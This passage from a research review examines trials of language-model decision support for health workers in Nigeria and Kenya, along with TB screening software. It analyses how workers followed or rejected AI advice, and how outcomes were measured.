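A trial could randomly assign families to receive advice with or without the explanation, then count completed referrals separately for children who needed one and children who did not. Suppose a worker refers 100 children, 80 of whom need to go, and an explanation raises the share who go from 50% to 70% in both groups. Sixteen more sick children would reach care, and four more families would make a needless journey. The researchers should also ask parents what they understood, since one worker in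 the jaundice study warned that too much explanation could cause panic.

The trial would need a third group in which workers explain the advice in their own words. In the 2021 interviews, 19 of the 21 workers believed families would trust them more than the app, so the app's explanation may add little to a familiar worker's own explanation.

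## A study in Nigerian clinics where physicians examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compares health workers' opinions of a language model's feedback in Kano, northern Nigeria, with the judgement of physicians who examined the same patients. The workers thought the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters, but the physicians saw little or no improvement.

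### Two plans for every patient

The study ran from January to May 2025 in two private clinics. Twenty-one community health extension workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker took a history, examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. The worker could make a drug conditional on a test result, such as a malaria drug only if the malaria test was positive. The worker then sent the note to a language model through the clinic's record system, read the feedback and revised the plan if they wished.

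A physician saw each patient after the worker, made an independent diagnosis and provided all the treatment. Research staff then offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician read all the results and rated the worker's two plans without knowing which came after the feedback.

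Each patient has two plans from the same worker, so differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. But no workers reconsidered their plans without feedback, and some of any improvement may have come simply from reconsidering the plan.

The physicians' ratings cover fewer patients than the rest of the study. In the first weeks, a software error meant that physicians always read the original plan first. They tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, so this error would have favoured the model. Abaluck and colleagues discarded these ratings and used only the 491 patients seen after they fixed the error on 25 February. The main results include ratings for 450 of them. Some of the others may be missing because of a month of trouble with the survey server, which Abaluck (2025) mentions in *Replication Package for Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

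Three academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine also reviewed 59 of the cases, two physicians to each case. They read the on-site physician's notes and the test results but did not see the patients. The researchers chose these cases because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so the cases are not typical of the whole group.

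### The reasons the workers saw

The researchers instructed the model to respond like a senior physician advising a worker who is still with the patient. Their instructions listed the tests available at the clinic and told the model to suggest only simple examinations, such as looking, feeling or measuring vital signs. They asked for two or three short recommendations and allowed the model to add a paragraph explaining them if that would help the worker.

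Abaluck and colleagues give one example of the feedback. A woman had a problem with a joint in her right leg and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the worker planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller. The model recommended measuring her blood pressure again and treating it if still high, inspecting the joint for swelling or redness, and reconsidering the naproxen. Below these recommendations, it explained that drugs like naproxen can raise blood pressure.

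This kind of written rationale should help a worker because it points to things the worker can check in a minute or two, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Its claim that a clearer diagnosis of the joint would reduce the need for return visits may echo a line in the researchers' instructions about return visits being rare. The model also put blood pressure first, although the instructions were to address it only if there were signs of a severe heart condition.

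A single example cannot show how often the feedback included reasons or how good they were. More importantly, the study cannot show whether the explanations helped, made no difference or made poor advice more convincing, because no group of workers received the same recommendations without reasons. Removing the final paragraph of the feedback for half the patients would have tested this only partly, because some reasons, such as "Given her hypertension", were inside the recommendations themselves.

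### What the workers changed and what they thought

After reading the feedback, the workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of notes, their diagnoses in 41% and their tests in 33%. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of encounters, or about three out of 642.

That figure reflects the survey's design more than the model's accuracy, because workers who reported an error had to describe it in writing, which took extra time. In a general questionnaire when they left the study, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the feedback had contained errors. Even so, 17 of 19 said they trusted the model's advice, and all 19 wanted to use the model in future. Eight of 18 found the feedback too long and wordy, although the researchers had told the model to be brief.

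### Different answers from different reviewers

The table shows how often the workers' original plans had a fault according to each measure, and how much this changed after the feedback. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Yardstick | Sample | Original plans | Change after feedback, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians: any error in treatment | 59 selected patients | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |
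| On-site physicians: any error in treatment | Same 59 patients | 93.2% | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| On-site physicians: any error in treatment | 450 patients | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Worker prescribed a drug that the physician did not | 660 patients | 81.2% | −1.1 (−3.1 to 0.9) |
| Worker made a diagnosis that the physician did not | 660 patients | 64.5% | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.7) |
| Wrong treatment, judged by test results | 1,416 pairs of a patient and a condition | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |

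The academic physicians' result is the only one that clearly favours the model. Part of the gap between 15.8 and 0.9 points comes from the choice of patients, so it is fairer to compare 15.8 with 3.6 points, since both cover the same 59 patients. Both estimates are uncertain enough that chance might explain the difference. However, the reviewers disagreed more sharply about which plan would do less harm. The academic physicians chose the revised plan 25 percentage points more often than the original, while the on-site physicians chose it 7 points less often.

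A manual review suggested that much of the disagreement between the academic and on-site physicians concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback led workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians thought this would benefit patients more than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in for a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets. Neither view is obviously wrong, so it would be unfair to dismiss the academic physicians' result as an effect of tidier notes.

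But the academic physicians reviewed cases remotely and could judge only what someone had written down. A Kenyan study of a similar tool also relied on experts who read notes, and the Kano results are a reason to be careful with such ratings.

The on-site physicians noticed some small changes. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, and the share that left out care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41.1%. But the number of tests that physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The feedback had no measurable effect on missing or incorrect diagnoses. When physicians compared the plans for overall harm, they rated 51% of pairs as equal and split the rest almost evenly between the two plans.

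### Weighing mistakes by the harm they do

The physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose if the worker's plan replaced their own, using a scale with examples drawn from medical research. On this scale, a child loses about 5 hours of healthy life from an unnecessary antibiotic, 11 weeks (about 370 times as much) from untreated uncomplicated malaria, and 28 years from not getting the right antibiotics for septic shock.

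By this measure, patients would have lost an average of about 42 days under the original plans. The revised plans reduced this by 6 days, but the true effect could range from 35 days saved to 23 more days lost. A few very serious mistakes account for much of the average, so a study of 450 patients cannot estimate it well. The results make a large fall in the number of errors unlikely, but they don't rule out a worthwhile reduction in harm.

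Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the benefits may be concentrated in a few patients with potentially severe errors, but the evidence for this is weak with either of the two figures they give. They write in the text that the most severe errors fell by 1.1 percentage points, which was significant only by a lenient standard. Their table shows a fall of 0.9 points, which was not significant even by that standard. The larger figure matches slides from September 2025, in which Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) presented earlier results under the title *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*

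### What the laboratory tests showed

The table shows how many patients with a positive result each plan would have tested, and how many tests it would have ordered for patients without the condition. Patients without the condition include those with no relevant symptoms, whom the researchers assumed to be negative.

| Condition | Patients who tested positive | Found by original plan | Found by revised plan | Found by physician | Negative tests, original plan | Negative tests, revised plan | Negative tests, physician |
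|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 37 | 60 | 16 |
| Total | 79 | 19 | 20 | 16 | 362 | 376 | 156 |

Workers ordered far too many malaria tests in their original plans. Only 2.6% of patients had malaria, but workers ordered a test that was negative, or would have been, for 52.2%. The feedback cut that share to 48.3%, still more than double the physicians' 22.4%. The paper's text gives 32.7% for the original plans, but that figure also comes from the earlier analysis, in which Sautmann and colleagues left out negative tests that the physician had ordered too.

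For anaemia, the feedback added 23 negative tests and found one more case, while 44 of the 49 cases remained undetected. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the model was poor at choosing whom to test. There is no sign that it chose well, but the numbers are too small to show that it did worse than chance. If the 24 extra tests had gone to patients picked at random from this group, they would have found no more than one case about a quarter of the time.

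More testing can be worthwhile even when most results are negative. For urinary tract infection, the feedback led to 15 more tests, one of them with a missing result, and these found one extra case. At about 50 cents a test, finding that case cost about $7.50. That is cheap if the patient benefits, although the price excludes the patient's time and the risk that more antibiotic use will increase resistance.

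These changes in testing did not measurably improve treatment. There was little room for improvement, because most workers had written that they would treat only after a positive test. By that standard, the original plans were wrong for only 7.4% of the conditions examined.

One malaria case shows that a health worker can respond wrongly to correct advice. The worker had planned a malaria test and a malaria drug. The model advised the worker to "ensure the malaria RDT test" (a rapid diagnostic test) "is positive" before starting treatment. The worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

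The patient did have malaria, so the revised plan would have provided treatment by luck. This is a missed case if plans are scored on tests, but it could be a success if they are scored on treatment. The model had given the right advice, and if the worker simply pressed the wrong button, a better explanation of why testing matters might not have prevented the mistake. A record system that required a test before saving a malaria drug would have caught it without AI.

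### Which recommendations the workers followed

To see whether the workers could tell good recommendations from bad ones, the researchers used GPT-5, a newer language model, to list the changes recommended in each piece of feedback. They also used it to classify whether each change would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it, and whether the worker had followed it.

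The feedback contained an average of 3.76 recommended changes per patient. On average, 1.980 of these would have moved the plan towards the physician's, and workers followed 0.739 of them, or 37%. Another 1.324 would have moved it away, and workers followed 0.444 of them, or 34%. The rest had no clear direction. If the physician's plan is the standard, workers were only slightly more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one.

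However, the overall figures hide differences between kinds of recommendation. The percentages in this table are calculated from the paper's averages per patient.

| Subject of the recommendation | Towards the physician's plan: followed | Away from the physician's plan: followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.252 of 0.488 (52%) | 0.150 of 0.429 (35%) |
| Laboratory tests | 0.178 of 0.369 (48%) | 0.219 of 0.486 (45%) |
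| Advice to the patient | 0.122 of 0.362 (34%) | 0.018 of 0.157 (11%) |
| History and examination | 0.178 of 0.733 (24%) | 0.050 of 0.219 (23%) |
| All | 0.739 of 1.980 (37%) | 0.444 of 1.324 (34%) |

Workers seem to have judged recommendations about drugs and advice much better than the overall result suggests, but they judged those about tests poorly. The overall gap is small partly because many of the helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination, and workers seldom followed recommendations of that kind, helpful or not. The paper gives no margin of error for these comparisons, so the differences between types of recommendation may be less clear than they look.

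The low figure for history and examination matters for explanations because a worker would check the model's reasons by asking another question or examining the patient again. But the figure may underestimate how often workers did this, because GPT-5 classified recommendations as followed or not by comparing the two notes. A worker who inspected the woman's joint again, found nothing new and left the note unchanged would probably count as having ignored the advice.

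Workers chose which prescription recommendations to follow, and their helpful changes outnumbered the unhelpful ones by 0.10 per patient. If they had followed every recommendation, the margin would have been 0.06. For tests, following every recommendation would have moved their plans further from the physicians'. An explanation that only made workers more compliant would therefore have been less useful than one that helped them choose.

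GPT-5's labels are a weak point because Abaluck and colleagues do not report having people check them, and the number of recommended changes depends on the method used to count them. In the September 2025 slides, Sautmann and colleagues reported 2.83 recommended changes per patient in the same study, about one fewer than in the later paper. In that preliminary analysis, they also found that the model's feedback addressed fewer than 10% of the differences between the workers' and physicians' plans. If so, the workers could not have closed most of the gap even by judging all the feedback correctly.

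The analysis plan by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) called for the academic physicians to judge whether the model had made mistakes and whether following a mistake had made a health worker's plan for the patient worse. Their answers would have measured overreliance directly, but the published paper does not report them.

### Why better notes helped only a little

Gaps in the workers' notes seem a likely reason for the poor advice. To test this, the researchers combined the physician's record of the patient's symptoms and examination with the worker's diagnosis and plan, then ran the model again with the same instructions.

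The better record improved the advice on tests. Recommendations that moved testing towards the physician's plan rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that moved it away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Recommendations about drugs showed no clear change. Across all topics, helpful recommendations stayed at about 2 per patient, and the model still made about 1.25 per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

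Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. The physicians may also have left things out of their notes, such as how ill a patient looked, or the model may have drawn different conclusions from the same facts. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which. The test also involved no health workers, so it does not show how they would have responded to the improved advice.

This weakens the idea that an explanation could correct the model's advice by prompting workers to record more signs. For the feverish girl with a cough, a reminder to look at her chest might change the whole decision. In the Kano clinics, where most patients were adults with a wide range of complaints, a fuller record would have changed the model's advice much less.

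### How far the results apply

The physicians are an imperfect standard. They found only 16 of the 79 positive cases in the laboratory results, compared with 19 for the workers' original plans, although the physicians ordered far fewer tests. If the model had recommended an anaemia test for one of the 45 anaemic patients whom the physician had not planned to test, GPT-5 would have counted this as a move away from the physician, even though the recommendation was correct. However, the academic reviewers who looked for serious errors in the physicians' own care reported them in only two encounters.

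Physicians could also have been biased for or against AI. When they guessed which plan came after the feedback, they were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was not perfect. They tended to prefer the plan they believed was assisted, which would favour the model, but adjusting for their guesses made little difference to the results. GPT-5 also rated the harm from both plans, and its ratings showed no significant improvement. However, it rated 96% of the original plans as capable of causing short-term harm, compared with the physicians' 52%. With nearly every original plan rated harmful, its ratings are not much use for telling the two plans apart.

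The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. Cutting malaria tests does little harm in that season, but the same advice during the rains could lead workers to miss sick children. Only 15 patients were positive for malaria, so the study was unlikely to show that the model recognised malaria well, even if it did.

The workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans and that researchers were watching. They had no patients demanding antibiotics and no clinic income to protect. In ordinary practice, they might make more mistakes for the model to correct, but they might also have less time to read its reasons.

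Sautmann and colleagues consider the workers better trained than average for their cadre. Their employer had taught them rules for avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs and antibiotics, and the researchers had warned them that the model could be wrong. A village worker with a few weeks of training would have more to gain from good advice but would probably be worse at noticing when the advice was wrong. The patients were also unusual for these workers, who said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician.

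The model used in the trial is now old. The trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists it as a September 2024 version of o1-mini. The summary of the *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) lists it as GPT4, but the registration is more specific and probably right. A newer model might give better advice, so the share of unhelpful recommendations may not be typical of current tools. A newer model would still depend on the worker's notes, and the worker would still have to decide which recommendations to follow.

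In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that support of this kind is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion is sensible for this tool, but broad for a study of two urban clinics and one model. The results are more convincing as a warning about measurement, since evaluators who relied on workers' satisfaction or on the academic reviewers would have judged the tool a success.

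The study also provides little evidence about the decision to refer a patient. The record of the trial on Syfrah shows that it excluded emergencies and injuries, which are often the cases where a quick referral matters most. Abaluck and colleagues' analysis plan included a test of whether the feedback brought workers' referral decisions closer to the physicians', but the published paper reports no result.

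## Trials that followed patients in Kenya and Tanzania

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool in two large studies of ordinary care. In both studies, clinical officers wrote better notes with the tool, but neither study found a measurable benefit to patients.

### What the clinical officer sees

The tool, AI Consult, reviews the note while the officer is still with the patient. Whenever the officer finishes one part of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, usually within a few seconds (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

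| Colour | Meaning | What happens on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick appears |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell appears, and the officer can choose whether to open the message |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up appears, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing |

An officer can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing.

In one case, an officer planned to give metronidazole, an antibiotic, to a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. A red alert appeared with the explanation that the drug does not help with simple gastroenteritis unless a parasite is the cause, and the stool test had shown none. The officer removed the drug. The explanation is easy to check because the stool result is in the same record, but it may not be the reason the model gave a red alert. Korom and colleagues list the colour before the explanation, and if the model writes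 them in that order, the explanation can only justify a colour already chosen.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other officers, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received. The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

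A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its estimates of how many visits it takes to avoid one error.

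| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The largest improvement was in the history and examination, where the score depends most on how much the officer writes down. Officers with the tool also wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. In the Kano study by Abaluck and colleagues, reviewers who saw only the notes judged the AI more favourably than the physicians who had met the patients did. Some of the improvement at Penda may therefore reflect more complete notes rather than better care.

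Two raters judging the same visit also agreed poorly on whether the treatment contained an error, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so this is less of a problem for the comparison than it looks.

Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. The raters did not know who had the tool, which gives some protection against bias, and the researchers have published their analysis code. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, 21.5% instead of 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because officers had already revised these notes in response to a language model.

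### Getting officers to act on the alerts

In the first month, officers with the tool were hardly more likely than those without it to resolve the problems it flagged. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. For the group without the tool, this count used the alerts that would have appeared if it had been switched on. The alerts included reasons, but the software was often slow, so some officers may not have seen them in time.

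Penda then made the software faster and began a campaign to get officers to respond to its alerts. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the officers, and managers discussed cases where an alert had improved care. Penda also measured how often each officer left an alert "in red", told officers how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who did well. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards, though the intervals around these figures overlap. The faster software and the coaching came too close together for the study to show how much each contributed.

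The "left in red" rate measures agreement with the model. An officer can lower it by correcting the treatment or by rewording the note. If an alert prompted the officer to check whether the feverish girl's chest was drawing in, the officer could probably clear it by typing "no indrawing" without lifting her shirt. A clinic that rewards officers for clearing alerts should therefore also check some of the patients.

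The colours did correspond to treatment errors, which physicians found in 68% of visits where the final colour for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. But about a third of the treatments with a green tick were still wrong in the physicians' view, and an officer who took the tick as approval would have missed those errors. Officers who left a treatment in red may have been right to do so in about a third of those visits.

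Officers may have learned from the alerts too. The share of visits in which the first response was red stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without the tool, but fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had it. Those officers may have become better clinicians, or better at writing notes that avoid red responses. Testing them without the tool would help show which.

In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only 39% of patients. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading sign of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

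All 36 officers who answered a survey about the tool said it improved their care. Another 21 officers with the tool did not answer.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics that followed patients much more closely. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

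The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a late referral or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, again without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed slightly more often when officers had the AI tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than when they did not (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

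This can happen when one group has more of its patients in clinics where failure is common. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics and still looks worse overall:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

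The real trial had imbalances of this kind. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. These imbalances are the most likely reason for the reversal, but the paper does not explain it. Differences between officers may also have contributed. The raw comparison includes fewer than 200 failures, so a few officers whose patients often came back could change which group did better.

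The adjusted figure is the better estimate and corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. It does not show that the tool worked, because the range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

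The trial's experts also rated 2,000 notes. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (1.25 to 2.34), and the result for diagnosis was similar. Prescribing did not measurably improve. Among the feverish patients whose prescriptions the researchers examined, antibiotic treatment was correct for 42% in the tool group (61 of 145) and 46% in the comparison group (79 of 170). Officers gave malaria drugs without a positive test to 6 of 30 patients in the tool group and 7 of 29 in the comparison group. These groups are small, so the trial could have missed a real improvement in prescribing.

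The screen also let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the experts may have been partly rating GPT-4o's writing. The same may be true of the Pakistani trial that gave points for listing findings. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, overstates this evidence.

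The trial's researchers suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement, but raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool. A likelier reason is that most such errors do not make patients noticeably worse within two weeks, since only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, seldom visibly harms the patient who takes it. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, compared with a cost of 4 cents for running the model. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and officers may have chosen cheaper drugs rather than fewer.

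### A thousand red alerts

The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, along with what the officers did about them.

| What the experts judged | Result, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The model's advice | 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 42 unsafe or inappropriate |
| What the officer did | 195 followed it fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
| Whether the officer's decision was justified | 284 justified, 716 not justified |

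This looks like large-scale underreliance. The experts must have found fault with at least 521 of the 805 decisions to reject some or all of the advice, even if they also faulted all 195 decisions to follow it fully. Overreliance can explain far fewer of the faulted decisions, because only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate.

But safe advice is not always necessary. An extra blood test may be harmless and appropriate but still a poor use of a patient's money, and an officer who skipped it would count as only partly following the advice. The experts also worked from the record, so they may not have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient had refused it. One officer in the earlier study complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. The experts had also read the model's advice before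 they judged the officer, so its reasons may have persuaded them too.

The sample also leaves out the visits where overreliance is hardest to see, those in which the model missed a problem and showed a green tick. All 1,000 visits had a red alert, which appears when the model flags a problem with the officer's plan.

Clearer evidence of overreliance comes from an older version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when officers clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The physicians judged that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of these visits, and that officers had adopted some or all of it in 67 of the 115 (58%). By contrast, when officers' first drafts contained a risk, the tool led them to reduce it in only about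 a fifth of cases. In 62% of all visits, officers changed nothing in response to the model.

Some of the mistakes would have been obvious to anyone who read the text, such as when the model interpreted "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It was harder to notice when the advice left out an important alternative diagnosis, as it did in 37 of the 115 cases. An officer whose final note also left out the diagnosis may have overlooked it anyway, so the 58% probably overstates how often the model misled officers. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result of the mistakes.

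Officers at the same clinics thus seem to have ignored much good advice and accepted some bad advice. More persuasive explanations might lead them to accept more of both. The red-alert sample had about 22 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. If officers became equally more likely to accept both kinds, patients would gain on balance unless an unsafe recommendation did more than about 22 times as much harm as a safe one did good. That could be true of a dangerous drug dose, but not of most advice about tests.

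### Whether the reasons mattered

Both Penda studies compared officers who had the whole tool with officers who didn't have it at all, so neither can show what the tool's reasons contributed. Officers could read a reason with every red alert and still followed only 19.5% of the advice in full, so giving reasons is not enough to make officers agree. They might have followed even less of the advice without the reasons.

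Penda could test the effect of explanations more easily than most providers, because AI Consult already returns the reason separately from the colour and the action. The software could hide the reason from a random half of officers. A full test would also need the other two groups from the four-arm design, one given an uninformative explanation and one without AI.

Officers' own accounts suggest what else such a test should measure. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) combined usage records from February to October 2024 with the views of 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers. According to the trial paper's summary, officers saw the tool as an aid that made them more thorough and left them in charge. These officers had used the older version, which they could consult when they liked, and may have felt differently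 about pop-ups. Agweyu and colleagues also cite Kenyan clinicians who lost confidence in AI when it suggested drugs that were unavailable or outside the local protocol. A worker can reject such advice without knowing whether its medical reasoning is right, so low acceptance may partly reflect the model's lack of information about which drugs are available.

### Tools that follow a visible guideline

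From 2019, before it used language models, Penda had rule-based decision trees in its record system that reminded officers what the guidelines required for some common conditions. The rule itself explained each reminder, and an officer could check it against the patient. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to more than 90% at Penda.

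That is a much larger change than AI Consult produced, but the figures are not comparable. Adherence measures whether officers did what the rule required, which is close to measuring agreement with the tool, while the later studies measured errors and treatment failures. Penda was also running other quality programmes at the time, and no group of officers worked without the reminders. The tool covered only a few conditions and left large gaps in history-taking and diagnosis.

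ePOCT+, a tool for managing sick children in Tanzania, also bases its advice on a guideline that the worker can see. Even if antibiotic prescribing or clinical failure fell compared with usual care, visibility could not take the credit, because the tool also tells the worker what to ask, what to measure and what to do next. To isolate visibility, a trial would need a second version that asked the same questions and gave the same advice but hid the rule.

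### A voice on the telephone

Many rural health workers have neither a computer nor a smartphone. CHEWA, a voice assistant for Nigeria's community health extension workers, needs only a basic phone. The worker calls a free number, describes the problem and hears a language model's answer. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) presents the assistant as a substitute for telephone advice from a physician. Such advice gave good results in an earlier Nigerian study but takes up physicians' time. PATH, a global health non-profit, also sponsored the Kenyan trial.

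According to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), recruitment for the study began on 26 June 2025 in the states of Kano and Oyo, with 100 workers and a target of about 3,000 patients. A PubMed search found no published results.

Medical experts review each transcript within the hour. If an answer is unsafe, an expert calls the worker back with a correction, and the team tries to reach the patient. These calls also offer a rare chance to measure overreliance on a model's real mistakes without leaving patients at risk. Before giving the correction, the expert could ask the worker what they had decided to do and why. PATH's announcement mentions only a satisfaction survey, which would not record those decisions.

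Spoken reasons may work differently from written ones. Workers who have trouble reading can follow spoken reasons, but listeners can't go back over a sentence while examining the child. CHEWA could test whether length matters more over the phone than in writing by giving some callers only a short instruction to look at one sign.

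## Screening and disease surveillance tools in use

Screening and surveillance tools flag a person or a place, and a health worker then decides whether to follow up. Most of the people these tools cover are healthy, so a worker's agreement with the tool is an even less reliable sign of a good decision than it is in a clinic.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the sick (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy (its specificity), producing 90 true alerts and 990 false ones. A worker who follows every alert always agrees with the tool but finds the disease in only about 8% of the people flagged.

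| | Follows every alert | Ignores every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 100% | 89% |
| Right about who has the disease | 90% | 99% |
| Sick people followed up, out of 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Healthy people followed up | 990 | 0 |

A worker who ignores the tool misses every sick person, despite agreeing with it 89% of the time and classifying more people correctly than a worker who follows it.

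Following a false alert can be the right decision, because the follow-up is usually a test rather than a treatment. One in 12 flagged people is sick, so testing them all is worthwhile if missing a case does more than 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary test.

Real programmes can have even more false alerts. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* tested software on the existing X-rays of 93,319 people in Yichang, China. The software flagged 13,515 people, of whom 229 (1.7%) had confirmed tuberculosis. Radiologists had flagged only 679, of whom 70 were confirmed cases. These counts imply that the software and the radiologists agreed on roughly 85% of people, although the radiologists had missed 159 cases that the software flagged. The 1.7% may be too low if some of the flagged people had undiagnosed tuberculosis.

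Alerts are right more often when more of the patients have the disease. *Computer-aided diagnostic accuracy of pulmonary tuberculosis on chest radiography* covers patients who already had respiratory symptoms, 7.8% of whom had tuberculosis, and 77 of the 146 alerts (53%) were right.

### The score, the threshold and the heatmap

Tuberculosis software gives each X-ray an abnormality score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The screening programme chooses a threshold, and people who score above it give sputum for a laboratory test. CAD4TB, a widely used product, can also lay a saliency map, or heatmap, over the X-ray.

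WHO (2025) maintains its 2021 conditional recommendation that programmes may use computer-aided detection software for TB "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* bases this on accuracy similar to that of human readers, not on explanations. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO approved six products in June 2025 and reiterated that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. WHO also tells programmes to calibrate the threshold for each setting, because a product's accuracy at a given threshold varies from place to place.

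A heatmap can affect a decision only if someone also reads the X-ray, as in three of the four arrangements that WHO describes. In the fourth, software replaces the reader.

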